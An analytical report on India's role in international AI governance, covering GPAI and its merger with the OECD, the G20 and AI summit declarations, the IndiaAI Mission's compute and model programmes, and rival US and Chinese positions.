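# India's international AI diplomacy: the Global Partnership on AI, Bletchley, Paris and the IndiaAI Mission

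## The forums India joined and the IndiaAI Mission

India has taken part in international efforts to agree on how to govern artificial intelligence since June 2020, when it became a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments advised by experts. It later chaired GPAI, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI in November 2023, co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025, and hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Throughout, Indian leaders have argued that governing AI means widening access to it as well as containing its dangers, above all for the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. At home, the government runs the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that pays for computing power, AI models, data and training.

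### The Global Partnership on AI

According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the partnership began with fifteen members: India, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. It now has 46 member countries and the EU. Members discuss policy and approve a shared programme of work, but GPAI does not make law. They draw on more than 500 specialists from government, companies, universities and civil society. Expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo test and pilot projects.

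Ministers meet in a Council, which sets the general direction. India won a vote in November 2022 to chair the Council and did so for a time. The Plenary, a meeting of all members held twice a year, makes most decisions, endorses policy papers and admits new countries. Admission requires consensus, so any member can block an applicant.

The partnership is based on the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Governments that adhere to it commit to promoting AI that contributes to inclusive growth and well-being, respects human rights and democratic values, is open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, works safely and securely, and leaves somebody accountable when it goes wrong. The Recommendation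 has no legal force, but the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out.

India is not an OECD member. Of the fourteen countries that founded GPAI with the EU, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD, and only India could plausibly present itself as a voice for poorer countries. India therefore helped found a body whose principles other governments had already written. GPAI's ties to the OECD became closer in July 2024, when the two merged their work on AI into an integrated partnership that kept the GPAI name and is supported by the OECD secretariat. The OECD says members take part "on equal footing", an assurance that matters mainly to the few members outside the OECD. Any country that wants to join must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year.

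India is not a member of the OECD, but it had a connection to the principles through its membership of the G20, a forum of the largest rich and developing economies. In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

### What the G20 agreed in New Delhi

India held the G20 presidency in 2023, and the leaders' summit in New Delhi that September produced the G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration. In the text kept by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the declaration covers AI in one paragraph at the end of a chapter on technology, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All".

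The leaders began with the prosperity that AI promises, then listed what governments must address for it to be developed responsibly: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias, privacy and data protection. They promised to work together on international governance to "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks". They also reaffirmed the 2019 principles and said they would try to share information on using AI in the digital economy. They chose a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes risks into account, and said they would promote responsible AI in pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. The paragraph does not single out frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which became the main subject of the Bletchley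 summit less than two months later.

The same chapter has much more on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared, state-backed digital systems such as those for identity and payments. India has built these systems for its own population and offers them as a model for AI. The leaders welcomed an Indian plan for a global online repository of them. India also proposed the One Future Alliance, which was to help low- and middle-income countries with skills, technical assistance and funding and, unlike the repository, would have needed money. The leaders only "took note" of this second proposal, which in diplomatic drafting means they acknowledged it without supporting it.

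### The AI summits, and what an endorsement is worth

The AI summit series has no founding treaty, permanent membership or secretariat. For each summit, one government offers to host, chooses the title and agenda, sends the invitations and leads the drafting of a closing text. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France with the AI Action Summit in February 2025. India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first held in the Global South. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

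The closing texts are declarations, which need no ratification and cannot be enforced in court. A government that ignores one risks little beyond embarrassment, whereas a state that has ratified a treaty is bound by it in international law and can face legal consequences for a breach. Newspapers often write that a country "signed" one of these texts, but "endorsed" is more exact because the government has agreed to the wording without taking on a legal obligation.

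The G20 case shows how little a diplomatic commitment can require. For its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), the G20 Research Group took one sentence from the AI paragraph, a promise to cooperate and hold further discussions on international governance, and graded each member for no, partial or full compliance in a chapter of about 85 pages. A government can keep a promise to hold discussions by attending meetings, and most governments would have attended them anyway.

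Declarations have some effect, chiefly on later declarations. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023, they adopted a declaration that cited both the Bletchley Declaration and the G20 declaration as steps towards international cooperation on trustworthy AI (text published by the OECD). Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, also referred to India's G20 presidency at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that India had "built a consensus" on AI during it (PMIndia transcript). Governments find it hard to refuse a phrase they have already accepted, and this is a good part of what a host gains.

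### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. This is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, confirmed in a 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the budget covers five years. IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, runs the programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

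The cabinet gave it seven components:

- IndiaAI Compute Capacity, to provide at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, through partnerships with private firms;
- IndiaAI Innovation Centre, to develop Indian foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications;
- IndiaAI Datasets Platform, to give start-ups and researchers one place to find non-personal data;
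- IndiaAI Application Development Initiative, to build AI tools for problems that ministries and state governments put forward;
- IndiaAI FutureSkills, to expand university courses and set up data and AI labs in smaller cities;
- IndiaAI Startup Financing, to fund young AI companies;
- Safe & Trusted AI, to pay for responsible-AI projects, home-grown tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks.

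Compute is by far the largest item. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, used a breakdown the government gave parliament in December 2024 to put compute subsidies at over 40 per cent of the total (reported in Sahdev, 2026, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*).

It is also where the government has most clearly beaten its target. Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the mission had secured 38,231 GPUs by 25 March 2026 (Lokmat Times, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). The chips belong to private suppliers, who bid to offer them by the hour. After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour, while approved users pay about Rs 65, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB). A subsidy covers the difference.

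Demand has not kept up with supply. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), published in October, quoted an unnamed senior official as saying there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates. For a further round of 10,000 GPUs, it planned to buy five years of chip time and allocate it as applications came in.

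Figures from the summer also suggest that the chips are underused. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026), a news agency's account of another reply to the Lok Sabha, reports that by August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours. That is about ten days of running time for each of the 38,231 chips. The total may leave out what the teams building foundation models use, so the real figure could be much higher, but it would have to be many times higher to keep the chips busy.

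By August the government had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, twelve for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property. ANI listed several models already released, including two language models from the start-up Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

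The ministry launched the mission's latest models, Chariot-1, on 26 November 2026, as IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams the mission selected, trained a language model and a speech generator from scratch in India. The speech model covers English and ten Indian languages. The team also devised a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from twelve Indian scripts onto 350 letters. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and the ministry said Chariot-1 needs up to 2.5 times fewer of them for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, which makes the text cheaper to process. The launch figures did not include a ranking against the leading American or Chinese models.

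Progress on data, applications and skills is harder to judge, because the government mostly reports counts. According to PIB, the data platform, AIKosh, had 11,000 registered users at the end of 2025 and held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. In July Prasada told parliament that officials had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries and had approved 543 data and AI labs (ANI, 2026, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*). According to the August reply, public institutions were using 20 AI tools.

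The official figures on training are hard to reconcile. A ministry release of February 2026, reproduced in The Tribune's *In less than 24 months India AI Mission has set up a foundation for development of AI ecosystem in the country*, described the mission as supporting more than 13,000 students. Five months later, Prasada reported that 686 fellowships had been awarded. The first figure seems more like a target than a count.

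Under Safe & Trusted AI, the government funds work on bias, deepfake detection, privacy and algorithm auditing. It has also issued national AI governance guidelines, and in July 2026 it was still setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute.

### The order of events

India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and hosted GPAI's ministers the following month. The cabinet did not approve the IndiaAI Mission until twelve weeks after the GPAI meeting, so India's early AI diplomacy relied on its digital public infrastructure and its G20 presidency.

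At the Paris summit, eleven months after the mission's approval, Modi spoke of "India's National AI Mission", said that India was building its own large language model, and offered to share the country's experience. *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), from the Embassy of India, Paris, records his announcement that India would host the next summit. The ministry organised that 2026 summit under the mission. The summit's discussions had seven themes, which the organisers called Chakras. According to a PIB backgrounder, one was Safe and Trusted AI, which is also the name of the mission's seventh component.

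| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | GPAI begins, with India as a founding member |
| November 2022 | GPAI members elect India to chair the Council |
| September 2023 | G20 leaders adopt the G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration |
| November 2023 | First AI summit, at Bletchley Park; India endorses the Bletchley Declaration |
| 13 December 2023 | GPAI ministers adopt the 2023 GPAI declaration in New Delhi |
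| 7 March 2024 | The Indian cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI meets in New Delhi; the 2024 GPAI declaration announces the integrated partnership with the OECD |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris, with Modi as co-chair |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, source of the 2026 summit declaration |
| 12 September 2026 | BRICS leaders adopt a declaration in New Delhi, with a passage on AI |
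| 26 November 2026 | The ministry launches the Chariot-1 models |

Several of these texts share the name "New Delhi Declaration", so a reference to it is of little use without the name of the body and the year. The G20 declaration of September 2023 has the name in its title. Three months later, The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use* applied it to the 2023 GPAI declaration. The OECD calls the July 2024 text the "2024 New Delhi Declaration", and the 2026 summit declaration often goes by the same name. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) also uses it for the September 2026 text of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

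## What India argues for, and the views that oppose it

Narendra Modi gave the fullest statement of India's position at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. Indian ministers have kept to it since, adding that countries should agree on rules at the United Nations and that every country has a right to build its own AI. Those who disagree do so for different reasons. Some want summits to deal with catastrophic risks first. The American government rejects global governance altogether, while China wants all states to take part in making the rules. Other observers accept India's aim but doubt that it can speak for the countries it invokes.

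### Modi's argument in Paris

Modi began with a test that anyone could try. An AI app can explain a medical report in simple language, he said, but if a user asks it to draw someone writing with the left hand, it will probably draw a right-handed writer, because such images dominate its training data. He then made his case in four steps, according to the PM India transcript:

1. AI is spreading at great speed and countries depend on one another for it, so governments need common standards that uphold shared values, address risks and build trust.
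2. Governance covers more than risks and rivalries. Governments should also promote innovation and use it for the good of the world.
3. Governance includes access for everyone, especially in the Global South, which most lacks computing power, talent, data and money.
4. Countries should therefore pool resources and talent, develop open-source systems (which anyone can download and adapt), build unbiased datasets and fit the technology to local conditions. India's digital public infrastructure offers a model.

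Modi did not explain why access should count as governance rather than as a matter for aid or trade. The best reason is that a country without chips, engineers or data cannot test an AI system, so it cannot tell whether a standard protects its people or argue for a better one. His opening example also supports treating access as governance. If a model serves left-handed people badly because few of them appear in its data, it will also badly serve speakers of languages that are rare online. Exclusion is one of the risks those people face, so a government that widens access also reduces harm.

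The model Modi offered is easier to question. He said India had built its digital infrastructure for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost. Once a state has an identity or payments system, each extra user costs little and other countries can copy the design. Shared datasets and open models work in much the same way, but developers of frontier AI must keep paying for chips and electricity to train each new generation. India's experience is therefore better evidence that a poorer country can spread the use of AI than that it can build the most capable models.

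Modi said little in the speech about the dangers of AI. He gave four sentences to lost jobs, saying that technology changes the nature of work without ending it and that people will need retraining. He gave seven to energy, calling for green power and more efficient models. He also listed cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes as concerns to address. Near the end, he spent two sentences, 28 words in a speech of about 700, on the fear that machines will surpass people. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, and replied that only humans hold the key to their future. People with this worry doubt that humans would keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and Modi gave them no reason to think humans would.

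### What Indian leaders added in 2026

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke in Geneva on 7 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created this forum, which is open to all countries, after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, in September 2024. ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) reports that Singh named three foundations for governance: human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. He also linked capacity to participation in governance, which Modi had not done in Paris. Before the Global South could take a meaningful part, he said, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today".

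S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, put the complaint more sharply on 22 September while chairing a meeting of Global South countries that India had convened in New York. He said these countries were in the front row of the global crisis but in the "back row of decision-making". According to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026), he wanted AI to remain "human-centric" and proposed that members share tools and frameworks they had developed themselves, which would reduce their dependence on richer countries.

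Four days later Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation had a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and plans for using them. He promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South and complained that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect", according to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). BRICS leaders had already declared in a July 2025 statement that all countries, whatever their level of development, have the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it, as D'Auria reported on Brazil's BRICS website.

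This right is hard to reconcile with the common standards Modi asked for in Paris, because any binding standard must limit what some countries do with their own models. Neither man said in these speeches which national choices a global standard could override, so India can ask for international rules without saying which ones it would follow.

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 September, Modi said the Global South must have "equal participation" in developing future technologies and making the rules for them, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The leaders' joint declaration was milder. In it they recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They also called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, inclusive, safe, secure and reliable,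 according to BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report. Any BRICS member can block a declaration, so the wording had to be acceptable to India, China and Russia. Foreign ministers had used similar wording in New Delhi in May, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The leaders' summit gave India's argument more backers but did not make it more specific.

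In all these speeches, "access" can mean using AI, being able to build it, or having a say in the rules. A government can offer one while withholding the others, and India's critics disagree partly about which one matters.

### Severe risks first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" on the day Modi spoke there. He wanted the next summit to give far more attention to security, including the risks that terrorists or other groups could use AI to make weapons and that powerful systems could act on their own. The British government, which had built the first summit around such dangers, declined to endorse the Paris text, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

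The argument for putting severe risks first is that a catastrophe might be irreversible, while a delay of a year or two in widening access to AI can be made up. Development banks, aid agencies and companies can all widen access, but few other meetings bring heads of government together with the people who run the leading AI companies. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, were perhaps only a couple of years away, according to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME. Yet Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spent most of their speeches on India's potential. Perrigo described them as being in "dealmaking mode", which suggests that it is hard to keep a summit focused on severe risks when both the host and the guests want to do business.

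India has said little in direct reply beyond Modi's two sentences in Paris and a general insistence that governments can pursue innovation and safety together. Jaishankar went somewhat further in late September 2026, when he co-chaired a session in New York on AI and international security. Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) reports that he asked governments to anticipate the consequences of AI and mitigate its risks, and warned that AI could help attackers with reconnaissance and finding weak points at sea. These are serious military risks, but he did not say that they should take priority over access.

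A better reply starts from Singh's point about capacity. Governments that cannot evaluate a model have to trust the safety claims of the companies and countries that made it. Altman gave another reason to spread the technology. He wanted to decentralise AI development because he feared that concentrated control could produce a global totalitarian regime. An editorial in The Hindu, which BISEP's *AI Cooperation* summarises, likewise argued that countries need broad, cheap collaboration to spread defensive uses of AI.

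The main disagreement is over what happens when capable models spread. Open-source release lets more people inspect a system and use it to defend themselves. It also lets attackers remove safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Modi presented open-source systems as a source of trust and transparency and did not mention these risks. His case is strong for models that diagnose crop disease or translate between Indian languages, but much weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon. India has not said at what point it would consider a model too dangerous to release openly.

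### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," Perrigo reported from the summit. Kratsios offered India and other middle powers an alternative. He said real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He argued that no country could realistically make every part of an AI system itself, but that it could buy infrastructure from American companies ("They build it; it's yours") and keep its independence.

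Kratsios's offer is a serious rival to India's programme because it promises access to AI without an international body. A hospital in Kenya that wants a diagnostic tool may get one sooner from a company than through such a body, and Kratsios could fairly point out that the Global South's lack of chips is a supply problem. But his offer does much less to help countries build AI or take part in making the rules. A country that buys its chips and models from American companies still depends on those companies for replacements and upgrades, and on the US government to allow the exports.

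Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, was also pessimistic about global talks. He told Perrigo that frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so other countries have no leverage to force a common discussion. Leicht was describing who has power, whereas Kratsios was saying what governments ought to do. Jaishankar's remark about the back row addresses Leicht's point only indirectly, because it gives a reason why affected countries deserve a say but no way to get one.

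India seems not to have answered Kratsios by name. The nearest thing to a reply is Jaishankar's claim in September that every nation may develop its own models. Both men put national choice ahead of outside control, but they differ over whether a country needs its own models to have that choice. In practice, India accepted part of the American offer, since many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms during the summit week.

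*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that the United States also endorsed the 2026 summit declaration. The endorsement is compatible with what Kratsios said, because the declaration created no authority over anyone. So India cannot treat it as American agreement that the world needs common rules.

### China's case for a forum open to all

China objects to a few countries writing rules for the rest. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, told the BRICS summit on 13 September 2026 that all countries should help develop international rules and that governments should give the UN more support. He was speaking of international rules in general, but he had already applied the idea to AI in Shanghai on 17 July. There he called for a "just and equitable" system of governance and announced a World Artificial Intelligence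 Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports.

The objection has force against GPAI, which follows OECD principles and lets its members veto applicants. It has less force against the summits, though they too are open only to those the host invites.

India and China agree on the principle that AI should be governed under the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries. BRICS foreign ministers called for this in September 2025 at a meeting India chaired, as SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports. The two governments disagree about who should lead. At the New Delhi summit, Xi offered BRICS an open-source AI community, with cooperation on language models and training courses, and invited members to join his new organisation. The offer was close to what Modi had asked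 for in Paris, but the leaders' declaration, negotiated under India's chairmanship, did not explicitly endorse it, according to BISEP. Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported on the day of the proposal that India had not yet responded.

India has reason to be cautious because China is its strategic rival, and a shared platform built on Chinese models would replace one dependence with another. China's new organisation also had fewer member countries than GPAI, with nearly 30 in September. Beijing's commitment to openness has limits too. According to BISEP, official commentary suggested that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models.

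On 25 September, Jaishankar gave something like a general answer to both powers. He wrote after a panel discussion in New York that the world "will not be defined by binary choices" and that countries would choose according to interests, values and trust (full post in Prokerala's *Global South's voice will continue to matter amidst geopolitical fragmentation, conflicts* (2026)). The Hindu's editorial called this sort of policy a middle path. The policy leaves India free to accept American investment and use Chinese open-source models at the same time, but it also leaves poorer countries unsure what India would support if the two powers made them choose.

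### Whether India can speak for the Global South

Some observers question India's sincerity. Perrigo found delegates in New Delhi who wondered whether the government was only posturing, and he judged that the summit was a trade fair and an advertisement for India as much as it was a place for diplomacy. Organisers expelled an Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work. The venue's slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", but authorities reportedly evicted homeless people from the road leading to it.

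Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, made a more substantial criticism. She said that speakers had used "lots of correct words" to support a story in which AI is inevitable, and that she was still waiting to hear about lost jobs, power supplies and the effect on artists. Her complaint bears on India's right to represent other countries, though she did not directly dispute it, because a government that avoids the problems AI causes at home is a poor guide to the problems it causes elsewhere. Modi had touched on jobs and energy in Paris a year earlier, but not on artists. His assurance that work only changes its form is little comfort to a country with a vast technology workforce when AI tools can write software.

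Modi said in his speech that the Global South's greatest shortages were of talent and computing power, but he then said that India had one of the world's largest pools of AI talent and was providing affordable computing power to its start-ups. India is thus unlike most of the countries it speaks for, and its interests may differ from theirs. It wants customers for its digital systems and investment in its data centres, while a small African state might prefer cheap access to foreign models over an Indian alternative.

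India's best reply is that other developing countries have accepted its lead. BRICS foreign ministers welcomed the AI Impact Summit in their May 2026 statement (NDTV, 2026), and Global South governments came to Jaishankar's meeting in September. This evidence is modest, because India was chairing BRICS at the time, ministers usually thank their host, and the September meeting was for "like-minded" countries. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, gave a better reason to take India seriously. She told Perrigo that no credible Western AI summit would have used that slogan, and she liked that India had made it respectable to discuss welfare and happiness. India can influence what other countries discuss even if it isn't typical of them.

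### The UN and the clubs

Singh told the Geneva meeting that the Global Dialogue must take place at the UN, which he called the world's foremost platform for building consensus on shared concerns, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). By then, India had spent six years in GPAI, held the G20 presidency and hosted an AI summit by invitation. It repeated its support for the UN at BRICS, which has eleven members.

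This is largely because the Global Dialogue did not meet until July 2026, so a government that wanted to discuss AI policy before then had to do much of it elsewhere. India's foreign ministry also described the Dialogue as a complement to other initiatives, which leaves room for smaller groups to work out ideas and bring them to the UN.

Timing is only part of the explanation, because India chaired the BRICS ministers' meeting that called for UN governance in September 2025 while it was preparing its own summit for the following February. Smaller forums let India chair, control the agenda and have its prime minister photographed with the heads of the leading AI companies. The UN could not easily offer this, and in the General Assembly India is one of 193 members. India's leaders are also ambivalent about the UN. Jaishankar called it indispensable but in need of reform, and at the BRICS summit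 Modi said that "outdated institutions" could not steer a changing world.

Singh called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but his own ministry describes its work as building capacity and promoting scientific understanding, transparency and oversight, with no power to make rules. India can therefore support the UN as the venue with little effect on its position in the clubs. This arrangement would be easier to defend if India had used its place in the clubs to bring in excluded countries.

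Evidence can test two disputes about India's AI diplomacy. The first is whether India's leadership changed who takes part. The lists of GPAI members and summit endorsers should show whether more developing countries joined, and when. The second is whether access to AI became a higher priority at the expense of safety. That depends on what governments promised about severe risks at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and on what they did afterwards.

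## Whether India's chairmanship widened the Global Partnership on AI

India won the election to chair GPAI's Council in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, according to *India to take over as chair of Global Partnership on AI* (2022). The current, previous and next chairs shared the work, so India did not lead straight away. In 2023 Japan was lead chair, France was outgoing chair and India was incoming chair, as a speaker explained in *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. India hosted the December 2023 summit as incoming chair and became lead chair in 2024. It led GPAI alone for only about six months, because GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI halfway through that year and India shared the chair with Slovakia for the remaining months.

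### What ministers promised in December 2023

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023 and approved a text of fourteen paragraphs, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). Four of its commitments bear on India's argument that governance should widen access to AI:

- Ministers supported India's plan for "collaborative AI", meaning projects to give members fairer access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, within the limits of intellectual property and data protection law.
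- They made sustainable agriculture a new priority.
- They promised to pursue a diverse membership, with a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries.
- They said they would strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

The promise on computing and data was the weakest. Ministers backed India's "intention" to support projects, but set no budget, amount of computing power or deadline. The sharing was also to be among GPAI members, and most poor countries were not members. Ministers backed building skills and infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries generally elsewhere in the declaration, but a university in Nigeria or Bangladesh had no claim on the shared computing unless its government joined GPAI. Whether most poor countries could share the computing and data therefore depended largely on the promise to widen the membership.

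Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for electronics and information technology, described the result more generously at a briefing that day. He said GPAI would focus on including countries from the Global South and would make the benefits of AI available to "all the people of the world", according to Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Reporters could not check this against the declaration because its text was not yet public, as Jain (2023) noted in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*.

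The declaration refers to "low and middle-income countries" and does not use the phrase "Global South". The two terms are close enough for a press briefing, but they cover different countries. Governments can argue about who belongs to the Global South, whereas income groups have published thresholds. The low- and middle-income groups include Serbia and Turkey, which few people would place in the Global South, and exclude Singapore, which belongs to the main caucus of developing countries at the UN. Because ministers chose the economic term, anyone can look up which countries their promise covers.

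Chandrasekhar also said members would spend the next few months drawing up broad principles and guardrails for AI, and might hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. Members met in July 2024, but by then GPAI had to decide its own future, and the declaration from that meeting is mostly about how the organisation would be run.

### Why GPAI merged with the OECD

GPAI's secretariat had worked from the OECD since 2020 under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. In *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, a concept note of June 2024, GPAI (2024) set out what happened next:

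1. During 2023 members tried to negotiate a new agreement and failed. They extended the old one by six months, to 30 June 2024.
2. At the December summit they accepted a proposal from the chair for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May.
3. On 7 March the group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.
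4. GPAI's Executive Council, a meeting of officials from member governments, chose the joint body the same day. It approved the details on 26 June.
5. Ministers had until 28 June to object in writing. If none did, the plan would count as approved.

The ministers' meeting in New Delhi opened on 3 July, three days after the hosting agreement expired. *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), published by India's electronics ministry (MeitY), presents the outcome as a consensus reached "after extensive discussions and deliberations" and as proof of India's leadership. Officials had held most of those discussions before the ministers arrived. India deserves credit for steering 29 members to an agreement after the 2023 talks had broken down, though the hosting deadline forced members to act.

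### What "equal footing" guarantees

GPAI had six members outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. These six risked having less standing in the partnership than the 38 OECD countries. The concept note therefore defines "equal footing" broadly, ruling out any distinction between members in discussions, decisions, the programme of work or the admission of new countries. The OECD also began arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for secretariat jobs, which had practical value because the secretariat drafts the reports.

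After officials discussed the plan on 4 June, one member asked for clearer wording on equal footing and control of the budget, and got it. GPAI did not name the member. India had an obvious interest in the change, but so did the other five member countries outside the OECD.

The OECD kept control of some matters. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules, and most of its money comes from the OECD's core budget. All GPAI members approve the partnership's budget, but it then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which only OECD members adopt. India thus has an equal say in how the partnership spends its money but no say in how much the OECD provides. The OECD's members also control the Recommendation on AI, which the partnership is based on and which they updated in 2024.

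The choice of chairs suggests that the guarantee has had some effect in practice. India shared the chair with Slovakia in 2024, Serbia shared it with Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea chaired the Council meeting of February 2026. Each pair consisted of one OECD country and one from outside the OECD, so non-OECD countries held half the chairs despite being only six of the partnership's 44 members.

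The steering group, which prepares decisions but does not take them, was less balanced. For the rest of 2024 it combined GPAI's steering committee with the leadership of the OECD's working party on AI. Of its fifteen countries, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD. Senegal was not on the published list, although Indian officials had announced its promotion to GPAI's steering committee at the December summit and presented this as a sign of inclusion. It is unclear whether Senegal had left the committee or the list was incomplete.

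### Lost independence or a better bargain

GPAI arguably broke its promise to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". Less than seven months after making that promise, GPAI recalled it in the 2024 GPAI declaration and, three paragraphs later, announced the partnership with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The new body kept the name, but this caused confusion. In a declaration adopted in Belgrade in December 2024, GPAI had to confirm that its official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

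Andrew Wyckoff, a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, took a much more favourable view of the merger in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). He argued that the old GPAI had three faults:

- Its structure gave control to its founders. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups. Other members felt little ownership.
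- Its budget was unstable. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and governments found it nearly impossible to send money to centres that belonged to other governments.
- Its members disagreed about its purpose. Many experts thought they would help make policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted GPAI only to produce practical tools for carrying out policy made elsewhere.

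Wyckoff thought OECD membership dues would steady the budget and that GPAI's experts would gain a direct route into OECD policy recommendations. His career gives him a reason to think well of the OECD, and he wrote only two months after the merger was announced, so his article is more a forecast than an assessment. But the failed hosting talks support what he said about GPAI's weakness. By his account, India and Senegal also had little independence to lose, because before 2024 GPAI already relied on the OECD for its secretariat and on France and Canada for most of its substance.

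The merger also replaced contributions of €54,000 with a €20,000 membership fee. That is a useful saving for a small finance ministry, but the chair must still normally pay to host a Council meeting, which favours richer candidates.

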